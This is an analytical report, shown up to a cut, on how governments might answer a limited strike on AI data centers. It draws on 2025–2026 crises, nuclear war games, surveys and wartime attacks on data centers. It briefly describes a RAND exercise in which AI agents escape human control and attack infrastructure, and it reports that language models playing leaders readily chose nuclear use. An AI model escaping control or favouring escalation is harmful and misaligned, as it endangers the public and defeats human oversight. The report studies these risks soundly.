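Pakistan responded with conventional weapons, firing short-range ballistic missiles and drones at Indian bases, apparently without doing much damage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) argues that Pakistan held back because it feared India could mistake any missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Reports that morning said Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister denied this within hours. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

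In November 2025 Pakistan created a new post, Chief of Defence Forces, and put the holder in charge of the Strategic Plans Division. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) says the change gave the army chief, Asim Munir, control of the nuclear arsenal and weakened civilian influence over it.

India's missile damaged Nur Khan air base but left the nuclear planners' offices standing. A nuclear warhead would almost certainly have destroyed both.

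The crisis may also have made the next one more dangerous, because each side believes that it controlled the escalation and won. An expert whom McClafferty interviewed called these conflicting beliefs one of the most alarming features of the crisis, because they encourage both sides to accept more risk.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites, Armavir and Orsk, and damaged at least one antenna. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that American officials feared Russia would see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its warning of a nuclear strike, and that the United States raised its concerns with Ukraine. The analyst Pavel Podvig told Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that Washington had probably hinted to Kyiv to be careful with certain targets.

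A year later, Ukraine attacked the bombers themselves. It smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks parked near air bases (CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*). Ukraine said it had hit more than 40 aircraft, but Moscow admitted to only several. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), Russia lost at least seven Tu-95MS nuclear-capable bombers, several shorter-range bombers and a radar plane. Keith Kellogg, the American envoy for the war, warned that attacking part of a country's "national survival system" raises the risk because nobody knows how the other side will react (Dhaka Tribune's *Ukraine attack on Russian bombers risks escalation*).

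Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although its written policy allows a nuclear reply to an attack that would disrupt its nuclear forces. The Carnegie analysis concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russia's nuclear policy is directed at the United States.

An obvious explanation for Russia's restraint after the radar strikes is that Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been blinding Russia to prepare for its own nuclear attack. American officials were worried because Russia could have suspected that the United States was behind the strikes. If the United States or China destroyed the other's AI campuses, the victim could not rule out a larger nuclear attack as Russia could with Ukraine, because both countries have nuclear weapons.

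### How far the limited replies carry over

Syria did not retaliate. Iran answered the June 2025 strikes with a symbolic attack, Pakistan answered India with conventional weapons, and Russia kept its war with Ukraine conventional. None of these governments used its full force to answer a limited attack.

Iran was attacked twice in less than a year by the same two enemies, which allows a rough test of whether victims adjust their replies to the attack. In June, it answered the bombing of three nuclear sites by firing 14 missiles at one American base. When the attackers later killed its leader and called for the overthrow of its government, it fired at targets across the region. Other things had changed by then, including unrest at home, and Iran had learned that its restraint in June did not prevent another attack. Still, the comparison suggests that a victim is more likely to hold back if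 it thinks its government will survive. An attacker who wanted a mild response to a strike on AI facilities would have reason to avoid attacking the victim's leaders or talking about replacing them.

The fighting between India and Pakistan shows that limited replies can become steadily more violent. Within four days the two countries went from strikes on alleged militant camps to drones, then to attacks on air defenses, then to missile strikes on major air bases. Each government thought it was responding in proportion. The conflict was fought with conventional weapons and killed fewer than 200 people. If each step had been a round of nuclear strikes, the death toll could have reached hundreds of thousands or more.

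All of these replies were also non-nuclear. Iran and Syria had no nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Russia did, but they would have had to be the first to use them. The victim of a nuclear strike on AI campuses would not, because the attacker would already have done so. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a state might respond to conventional sabotage of its AI than of what it would do after a nuclear explosion.

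Outsiders helped end or contain three of the crises. In 1969, Kosygin sent Beijing a request for a meeting through the Vietnamese government, and Qatar mediated the ceasefire between the United States and Iran. American officials made repeated calls to India and Pakistan, and according to the Stimson Center, intelligence had alarmed them even before the Nur Khan strike. India maintains that it and Pakistan negotiated their ceasefire themselves (Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*). In a conflict between the United States and China, other governments could carry messages, but none would have as much influence over the two as Washington had over India and Pakistan.

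McClafferty cites earlier research that found India and Pakistan had contained past crises partly because each trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear war. A strike on AI campuses would put the victim close to that choice from the start, especially if the attacker demanded that it never rebuild them.

### Why later victims would distrust a limit

The two attacks on Iran are the strongest evidence against trusting an attacker's promise to stop. After the American bombing in June 2025, Iran made a small, carefully announced reply, accepted a ceasefire and returned to negotiations. Just over eight months after the bombing, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader.

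Iran's restraint in June may not have caused the second attack. The protests, the dispute over inspections and the claims of rebuilding came between the two attacks, and a harsher reply might have brought a bigger attack sooner. Israel never followed its strike on Syria's reactor with a comparable attack on the Syrian leadership. But a government that has just lost four campuses would probably pay more attention to Iran, because that case is more recent and involved the United States.

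Iran's position after June also fits the problem Pauly describes, in which complying with a demand can leave a state more exposed. Letting inspectors into the bombed sites might have weakened the claim that Iran was rebuilding, but could also have shown its enemies what had survived. Keeping them out made American suspicions harder to disprove. A state with damaged AI campuses might find it even harder to prove it was not rebuilding, because chips can run in ordinary buildings and have many civilian uses.

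Leaders would also be suspicious of negotiations. In 1969, Mao and Lin wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was using talks as cover for an attack. But Iran was attacked during periods of negotiation in June 2025 and February 2026, so a leader who suspected an attacker's offer of talks today would have better evidence than Mao did.

The second attack on Iran, however, came months after the first. That precedent gives a victim little reason to launch its missiles before the first warheads land. It gives more reason to use a ceasefire to disperse the remaining chips, protect the leadership and prepare for another strike. An attacker watching those preparations could take them as proof that its rival was rebuilding for war.

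### The attacks that never happened

The record probably makes restraint look more common than it is, because attackers choose their targets partly by how they expect the victim to react. Israel struck Syria after studying Assad and giving him a way to avoid retaliating. In 1969, China threatened the Soviet Union with a long war, and the Soviets did not attack China's nuclear sites. Gerson's evidence suggests that Moscow may never have intended to attack, but Soviet leaders did fear an invasion by China's huge army.

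An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that five of 10 states would hold back after a limited attack and the other five would start a major war. An attacker predicts each state's response correctly 80% of the time and attacks only those it expects to hold back. It would attack four of the five restrained states and, by mistake, one of the others. Four of the five states attacked (80%) would then show restraint, even though only half of the 10 would do so if attacked.

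A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI might decide that even a major war was better than waiting, and attack a state it expected to hit back hard. If it ignored the likely reply altogether, the share of victims showing restraint in this example would fall from 80% to 50%, before accounting for the use of nuclear weapons.

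## How players and the public respond to limited nuclear attacks in games and surveys

Iran, Pakistan and Russia were all responding to conventional attacks, but war games and survey experiments can include a nuclear one. In a war game, players take the roles of leaders or commanders in an invented crisis, and umpires work out the effects of their moves. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story and compare their answers.

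Most nuclear war games are about a conventional war in Europe or over Taiwan, in which one side uses nuclear weapons because it is losing. A strike on AI campuses might come in peacetime, from a state that is losing only a technological race. None of the games below was about a strike on data centers, so they are useful for the replies that players considered and the arguments that changed their minds.

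### Proud Prophet

In June 1983 several hundred American officers and officials began Proud Prophet, a game simulating a war between NATO and the Soviet Union that ran day and night for 12 days. The Pentagon has released only a heavily censored report on it. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, from the U.S. Army War College, reconstructs the game largely from participants' accounts. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of limited war, suggested the game and led the umpires. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the main decisions through stand-ins.

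The Soviet team opened with biological and chemical weapons. When its armies started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied with similar weapons, aimed at stopping NATO's reinforcements, and the front stabilized.

The two sides could have stopped there, but they went on to use larger weapons, which wrecked ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Europe. They then used strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, but neither side had yet hit the continental United States or the European part of the Soviet Union. Weinberger then ordered the massive nuclear attack that was the last stage of NATO's doctrine, and the simulated death toll reached half a billion.

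Both sides had used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither believed the other. According to the official report on the game, signals that one side thought simple and clear were "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". American planners had assumed that Soviet leaders would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but the Soviet team kept fighting. An attacker that hits four campuses and announces that it has finished would be making much the same assumption.

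The players also followed NATO's doctrine, going through its three stages in order. A president who had lost four AI campuses would have no such sequence to follow, and the American policy of 2022 favors ending a nuclear war at the lowest possible level of damage. The Soviet decisions are weaker evidence than the American ones because American officials made them, relying on American experts' understanding of Soviet war plans.

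The game seems to have changed the views of its most senior players. Paul Bracken, who recorded it, wrote that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards discarded several strategic ideas, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons.

### The White House games of 2016

In 2016, the US National Security Council played the same scenario twice with different people. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic state, starts losing to NATO's conventional forces, and fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO troops or a base in Germany. The journalist Fred Kaplan revealed the games in his book *The Bomb* and discussed them in an interview with Stover (2020), *Trump’s nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of “The Bomb”*.

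The first group, the deputy heads of departments and agencies, began by discussing which nuclear weapons to use and where, according to The Insider's *Not waiting but preparing*, which draws on the book. Colin Kahl, Vice President Biden's security adviser, then argued that the United States had a rare opportunity to unite the world against Russia, which would be the first country to use a nuclear weapon since 1945. A nuclear reply would waste that chance, and nobody could explain how it would help to win or end the war. After hours of debate, the civilians and the officers agreed that at least the first reply should be conventional.

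A month later the cabinet secretaries and military chiefs heard the same arguments and rejected them. Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter said that America's alliances depended on its willingness to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack.

The group then had trouble choosing a target. It rejected Kaliningrad because Russia might respond to a strike on its own territory by hitting American territory. It rejected striking Russian troops in the Baltic state because that would kill too many allied civilians. Most of the group ended up supporting a nuclear strike on Belarus, a Russian ally that had taken no part in the invasion. Kaplan told Stover that these officials never worked out where to aim, which suggests that few of them found Belarus a convincing compromise.

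After a Chinese strike on four American campuses, some of these arguments would change:

- **Credibility:** Carter was worried about allies' faith in American promises. If officials felt bound to use nuclear weapons after an attack on troops in Europe, they would probably feel at least as much pressure after one on American soil.
- **The attacker's homeland:** The group spared Russian territory to protect American territory. That reason would be much weaker once the attacker had hit the United States, though a president could still fear a second strike on American cities.
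- **World opinion:** Kahl's argument would be stronger, because the attacker would have used nuclear weapons against civilian businesses, perhaps in peacetime.
- **A conventional reply:** In 2016 this meant continuing a war that NATO was already winning. After a strike out of the blue, the president would have to start one.

The Pentagon held a similar exercise in February 2020 with Secretary of Defense Mark Esper. According to The Cipher Brief, Russia fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at a NATO site in the scenario, and the person playing the president authorized a low-yield reply against a target officials described only as Russian. The Pentagon had recently announced that its new low-yield Trident warhead was in service, so it had a reason to tell reporters about an exercise in which such a weapon was useful.

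### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

The most useful recent games come from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham) summarizes 15 runs of one game, three of which ended in nuclear catastrophe. The full report, *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian and colleagues, 2024), describes how 85 players fought over a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, under rules that let them continue after the first nuclear explosion.

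In 12 of the games, the Chinese team's invasion began to fail. Seven of those teams then chose to use nuclear weapons, typically between 12 and 30, because they thought defeat might end Communist Party rule. The table shows how the American teams responded.

| American reply | Games | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
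| Attacked Chinese cities, or targets inside them | 3 | All-out nuclear war |
| Attacked Chinese military forces in the field | 1 | China lost its foothold on Taiwan, and the island's status did not change |

The only nuclear reply that turned out well for the United States was small. In *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Matthew Cancian, one of the game's designers, explains that after China used nuclear weapons against Taiwanese ground forces, the American team used eight warheads against Chinese ground forces on the island, and both sides then accepted peace. The American reply undid the gains from China's attack. A nuclear strike could not restore four ruined campuses, so the nearest equivalent would be to set the attacker's AI project back by as much.

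In two of the 15 games, the American team launched a large attack on China's nuclear forces, and it failed both times. Each time, China still had mobile missiles, used them to destroy several American cities, and got a favorable settlement.

Some American teams tried to ignore the Chinese nuclear attack and keep fighting with conventional weapons. China then used more nuclear weapons, and those teams had to choose between a nuclear reply and withdrawal. This result may be a poor guide to a strike on AI facilities. The Chinese teams had a reason to fire again because they were still losing the war, whereas an attacker that had destroyed the AI campuses it targeted would already have much of what it wanted, at least until the victim rebuilt.

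Some of the American teams that started the three disasters were aiming at military or economic infrastructure that happened to be in cities, not trying to kill civilians. An American reply against SMIC's chip plants in Beijing would risk a similar disaster, more so than a reply against a remote data center.

Two of the 15 games included an attack closer to a strike on AI facilities. In both, the Chinese team opened the war with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would kill few people directly. One American team answered with a pulse of its own, and the other did not respond. Neither choice led straight to a larger nuclear exchange, and both wars continued with conventional weapons until the invasion began to fail. These attacks still differ from a strike confined to AI facilities, because a pulse leaves no blast site with a crater and bodies, and the players were also fighting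 a wider war.

These are very small numbers. Suppose that attacks on targets in cities lead to all-out war only half the time. Three games in a row would still end that way with a chance of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or one in eight. The single success is weaker evidence. If a limited reply against forces in the field worked only a quarter of the time, there would be a 25% chance that it worked in the one game where a team tried it.

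The designers warn against treating the results as a probability of nuclear use, because they told players to act as military commanders and kept politics to a minimum. Real political leaders might be more cautious. The results are better evidence of what worried the players. Neither conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland nor damage to their nuclear systems led Chinese teams to use nuclear weapons, which supports Wu Riqiang and other critics of the entanglement argument. The players cared most about the consequences of defeat and whether they had an acceptable way out.

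### Other Taiwan games

*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Heritage Foundation, 2026) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that the two sides could keep the fighting below a large strategic exchange, though the war might be long and indecisive. The report draws on an exercise that introduced nuclear weapons three weeks into a war in 2030. The exercise had only 15 participants, divided into an American and a Chinese team.

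The CSIS games are consistent with this, since most also ended without an all-out nuclear war. But the Heritage study found that the United States would be badly short of smaller nuclear weapons, while no American team in the CSIS games thought it lacked the means for a limited reply. Each finding fits its authors' views on arsenal size. Matthew Cancian, of the CSIS study, opposes a larger arsenal and lists Heritage among the groups that want one.

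CNAS (2023) ran two exercises in which the Chinese team made nuclear threats at the start of the war to keep the United States out. In one of them, the Chinese team later used a low-yield weapon. According to the study, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, the Chinese teams were willing to consider using one because they did not believe the Americans would reply with a nuclear weapon. The American teams had trouble believing that China would use nuclear weapons at all.

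An attacker planning to hit four campuses would have to make the same bet as those Chinese teams. The White House games suggest it is a bad bet, because the cabinet-level group rejected a purely conventional response even though nobody could name a good nuclear target. The American teams' disbelief also matters, because a government that has never taken the possibility seriously will have no plan for it.

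### Games designed as experiments

Most war games are hard to compare because both the players and the events differ from one game to the next. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to get closer to an experiment. Teams faced the same crisis, but the researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one.

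Teams that knew their own command system was vulnerable did not rush to use their nuclear weapons for fear of losing control of them. Teams that held a cyber weapon and trusted it too much were more dangerous, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability acted more slowly, by encouraging teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch or to automate the decision.

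The first result is fairly reassuring for a strike on AI campuses. If an explosion also damaged a nearby command post, fear alone might not make the victim launch at once. The last result points to a danger in the following days, when a government expecting a second strike could give more people the authority to launch. A false alarm or a frightened officer could then start the larger war. However, the players faced a possible cyberattack, and four nuclear explosions would be far more frightening.

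The nuclear threat in a game can also make players more hesitant. In an excerpt from *The Second Nuclear Age* on Macmillan's website, Paul Bracken combines several American and Israeli games about a nuclear-armed Iran into one story. Players expected Israel to hit back harder when Hezbollah fired deadlier conventional weapons, but the Israeli team held back its navy and called off strikes on Syria because it did not know where Iran's limits were. The American team promised to punish any nuclear attack on Israel, then found it had no plan to do so. The player acting as president did not want to be the first leader "to kill five million people in an afternoon".

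### Games about an AI race

In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments, such as the United States and China, and as technology companies developing AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers have seen governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying an extremely powerful system. The developers have grown more worried about this over time. They also found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI progress without stopping it, and make the competition less stable.

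The game supports the idea that a state might attack a rival's AI project, since players have chosen military action without being told to. But it does not show whether the attacked government would hit data centers in return. A game also has to end within hours or days, and players who know that someone is about to build a decisive system may attack more readily than a government that has only uncertain estimates.

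RAND runs two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 people act as the president's cabinet-level security advisers during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A massive cyberattack of unknown origin hits the United States. About a week later in the story, investigators trace it to AI agents that have escaped human control.

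The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted a response that was incompatible with the responses favored by those who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI. Participants also asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a response plan written before the crisis.

The scenario involves cyberattacks that damage infrastructure, with no nuclear weapons and no strike on data centers. It is most relevant to the period before a nuclear strike, when a government might be losing training runs to sabotage it cannot trace. After a nuclear strike by submarine or cruise missile, advisers might also spend the first hours arguing about which country to respond to.

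### Language models as players

Researchers can run a game with language models hundreds of times for little money, which would solve the problem of small samples if the models behaved like human leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three advanced models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. The models readily used nuclear weapons but rarely launched large attacks on the other side's homeland. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even under severe pressure; at most, they reduced the level of violence.

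The models differ sharply from people on that last point. In the CSIS games, two of the seven American teams that faced Chinese nuclear use in a crisis withdrew from the war.

In an older experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario or the instructions had large effects. When the researchers told the models to simulate a debate among advisers, the advisers agreed far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

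The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found the opposite when a human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans kept escalating to show that they were willing to confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

These results are weak evidence about what a government would do, partly because they disagree. Models also have no family in the target area, no office to lose and no fear of dying. Payne argued in earlier work that AI systems lack the bodily and emotional basis of human judgment about war. Models also learn from strategic writing and fiction in which crises tend to escalate, since crises that end quietly make less interesting stories. The 2024 models are several generations old, but newer ones would have the same limitations. Because models are sensitive to wording,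 someone designing a game about AI campuses could try many versions on a model first to find which details are worth testing with human players.

### What surveys add

In the United States, the public has no say in the first half hour after an attack, but its opinion could matter a good deal in the following week, when a president who had waited to respond would have to defend that decision.

A study that Kaplan reported on in *The Real Nuclear Option* suggests that a taboo against nuclear weapons would not hold the public back, contrary to what many scholars have thought. In the study, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American aircraft carrier. In the scenario, an American invasion has stalled, and taking Tehran would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers.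 The alternative is a nuclear attack on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering.

About 56% of respondents preferred the attack to the ground war when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and support fell only to about 48% when it would kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the attack. Support was higher still when conventional bombs would kill the 100,000.

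A conventional alternative can reduce support for a nuclear strike. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) gave respondents a choice between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. Few wanted the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to destroy the laboratory. Support for the nuclear strike rose steeply as the conventional strike became less likely to succeed.

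In both experiments the United States would be using nuclear weapons first. After four nuclear explosions on American soil, support for a nuclear reply would probably be higher, because respondents would no longer have to break a taboo and many would want revenge. But in the Iranian scenario, a nuclear strike would save the lives of 20,000 soldiers, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A nuclear attack on Chinese data centers would save no soldiers and could lead to the loss of American cities.

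The choice of target in these surveys also matters. A conventional missile that can reach a data center can destroy it about as reliably as a nuclear one, and respondents who learned this might prefer the conventional missile, as they did with the laboratory. If they learned that the Chinese campuses lay beyond the range of most American conventional missiles, support for the nuclear option would probably rise.

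A survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited by Payne, found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government that had lost four campuses might therefore see an advantage in automating its reply to a second strike. In the games with 580 players, teams with vulnerable command systems were also tempted to automate retaliation. An automated reply would be especially dangerous in this case, because what looked like four more missiles might be another limited strike or a false alarm.

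### Why the results differ

In the CSIS, White House and Pentagon games, American teams settled on a reply to an enemy's nuclear attack in 10 cases, excluding the two electromagnetic pulses. Seven of the 10 replies were nuclear. The real governments in the previous section responded much less harshly, probably because none of them had suffered a nuclear attack. Seven of the 10 cases come from one game in which the enemy usually fired a dozen or more weapons, so the result is not a forecast.

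Seniority seems to matter, but the evidence is mixed. In 2016 the more senior group chose a nuclear reply. Its members were responsible for alliances and the country's reputation, and cited both as reasons. But the two groups also contained different people, and one persuasive adviser had changed the course of the first discussion, so comparing the two meetings cannot separate the effect of rank from that of personality.

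Officials appear more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons first. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the records of American political and military games from 1958 to 1972 and found that elite players were generally unwilling to cross the nuclear threshold. Survey respondents decide alone and within minutes, while players argue for hours and must consider the enemy's next move. The deputies in 2016 first chose nuclear weapons but ended up rejecting them, so the time to argue may matter as much as expertise. A victim with a secure second-strike force could take that time before responding.

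The wording of the scenario determines much of the result. Designers need a reason for a state to use nuclear weapons, and they usually choose imminent defeat. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a recent game in which Russia uses a few nuclear weapons for that reason. Players may conclude that a desperate enemy will fire again unless they let it save face. They might be less willing to offer anything to a confident enemy that had just destroyed a fifth of their country's compute.

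Nobody knows which way the absence of real danger biases the results. Players may take risks they would refuse in a real war, and some may escalate just to see what happens. But the games can still provoke strong emotions. Bracken saw tension and anger spill over into lunch and coffee breaks, and the scale of the escalation in the CSIS games surprised both the players and the designers. Real leaders would be more frightened and would know less. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that communications and damage assessment would be much worse in a real nuclear war than in a game, where an umpire can tell the players what a warhead hit.

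The largest gap concerns China. American officials played the Soviet side in Proud Prophet, and members of the American intelligence community played China in the CSIS games. These players know a great deal about Chinese forces and doctrine, but they did not grow up in the Chinese system and would not answer to its leaders. Their choices show what well-informed Americans expect Beijing to do. If the United States struck Chinese AI campuses based on such games, it would be relying on its own guesses about how China would reply.

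## Attacks on data centers in the wars of 2026

In 2026 armed forces deliberately attacked commercial data centers for the first time. Iran hit Amazon sites in the Gulf during its war with the United States and Israel, and Russia and Ukraine hit each other's data centers in the fifth year of their war. All the weapons were conventional, but real governments now had to decide whether to answer the loss of a data center by destroying one of the enemy's, a choice the war games had not covered.

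### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

The first attack came on March 1, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

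Whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site is less certain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Iran's Fars News Agency, which called the attack deliberate and said its purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. That wording suggests Iran suspected military use but did not know of any. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

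On March 11 a missile hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to a newspaper report cited in NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. The article adds that the missile apparently came from American or Israeli forces.

On March 31 the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, threatened 18 companies that it accused of supplying targeting data for assassinations of Iranians. The list in IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) includes Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir, but also Boeing, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. Iran described the companies as American, though one of them, G42, is Emirati. Amazon was not on the list, yet on April 2 the IRGC said it had struck Amazon's site in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai. The *Financial Times* had separately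 reported a drone strike on the Bahrain site on April 1. Nobody has verified the claim about Oracle.

A day later an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video showing a satellite image of the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, a $30 billion AI project planned for OpenAI. He threatened to attack it if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, as President Trump had threatened to do, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). The ceasefire began five days later, and Iran is not known to have attacked the campus.

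In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, and American forces bombed Iran on 10 consecutive nights. On July 21 the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not confirm this in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. On July 24 the IRGC claimed to have destroyed the one building still standing there, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026). An Iranian news agency had already reported in April that the IRGC claimed to have "destroyed" the same facility, so these announcements are poor evidence of the damage.

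| Date | Target | How well established | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage | Military use of the cloud |
| March 11 | Bank Sepah, Tehran | Press report | None known |
| April 1–2 | Amazon, Bahrain | Press report and Iranian claim | Killing of Iranians |
| April 2 | Oracle, Dubai | Iranian claim only | Killing of Iranians |
| April 3 | Stargate, Abu Dhabi | Threat only | Possible American attacks on power and desalination plants |
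| July 21–24 | Amazon, Bahrain | Iranian claims only | American strikes on a nuclear plant construction site |

### What Iran was answering

None of Iran's attacks was clearly retaliation in kind. The war began with strikes on Iran's leaders, missile sites and navy, and Iran hit Amazon the next day, before any reported strike on an Iranian data center. According to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Iran carried out the July attack because the United States had bombed the site of a future nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

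Iran gave a different reason for each round of attacks and threats, but kept targeting Amazon in Bahrain. It probably chose the site because it was American, expensive and within reach. A Georgia Tech researcher makes a similar argument in an article for NDTV. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and by early April four had struck data centers. Others got through to airports and hotels. Data centers are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own, so they may have been targets of convenience.

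However, CSIS counted 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE on Iran's target list by March. The length of the list suggests a policy of attacking such sites, though Iran could have planned to attack data centers and still have chosen them for convenience. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain* reports that in July the IRGC also claimed to have struck a missile defense radar and an F-15 aircraft in Jordan, so Amazon's site was apparently one of several American targets.

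The claim about military use has some basis. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs on Amazon's cloud, and news organizations reported that American forces used it for intelligence work during the strikes on Iran. But the United States requires cloud companies to keep government and military data on American soil or at Pentagon bases. Researchers at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, knew of no special permission to move such data to Amazon's Gulf sites.

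The Stargate threat came closest to a matching reply. Zolfaghari threatened one kind of costly civilian infrastructure in answer to attacks on another. Iran could not realistically destroy power plants in Texas, so it picked valuable American property near Iran. A state whose AI campuses were struck might also have to choose from the targets within its reach.

The Tehran strike came 10 days after the first attack on Amazon, so it could have been retaliation in kind. But nobody is reported to have given that as the reason, and a state bank would be a plausible target in its own right.

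### Ukraine's reply in kind

The clearest case of retaliation in kind comes from the war in Ukraine, where Russia stepped up attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War's view that the Kremlin was doing badly on the battlefield and looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine, including by weakening its economy.

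Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry justified strikes on two companies' data centers in Kyiv by saying they supplied fast internet to Ukrainian forces. The ministry said the strikes had put those forces on a "digital detox". By October 8 Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

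That day Ukrainian drones hit a data center in the town of Sasovo belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. President Zelensky said that Russia had been hitting Ukraine's data centers and added, "We hit back." His remarks appear in Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). More attacks followed quickly:

- **October 9:** Ukraine hit a second Yandex site, in Kaluga.
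- **October 10:** Russia hit a data center in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv.
- **October 11:** Ukraine hit a third Yandex site, in Vladimir.
- **October 14:** Ukraine hit the data center of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo.
- **October 18:** Ukraine hit a data center in St. Petersburg serving the social network VKontakte.

Ukraine also struck a Russian finance ministry data center that reportedly holds tax records, according to *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* (Tom's Hardware).

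The Russian attacks gave Ukraine a public justification for the strikes, but retaliation was probably not its only motive. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places them in a longer campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on. The choice of sites also suggests an interest in AI. The three Yandex data centers housed all of the company's working supercomputers, and Balakovo was due to get Russia's most powerful one in 2027, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*.

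The exchange went beyond one round, and the two sides disagree about who started it. On October 15 President Putin said of Ukraine, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) treats this as a warning about the Yandex and Sberbank strikes. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) finds it unclear whether he meant attacks on Russian data centers or Russia's attacks on Ukrainian ones. Putin had also been talking about warehouses and energy, and if those are included, each side can name an earlier offense by the other. India and Pakistan also disagreed about who started their exchange in 2025.

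Both sides attacked refineries, power stations and ports as well as data centers, so the exchange never tested whether enemies could keep to a limit of "AI facilities only".

### Outages and lost data

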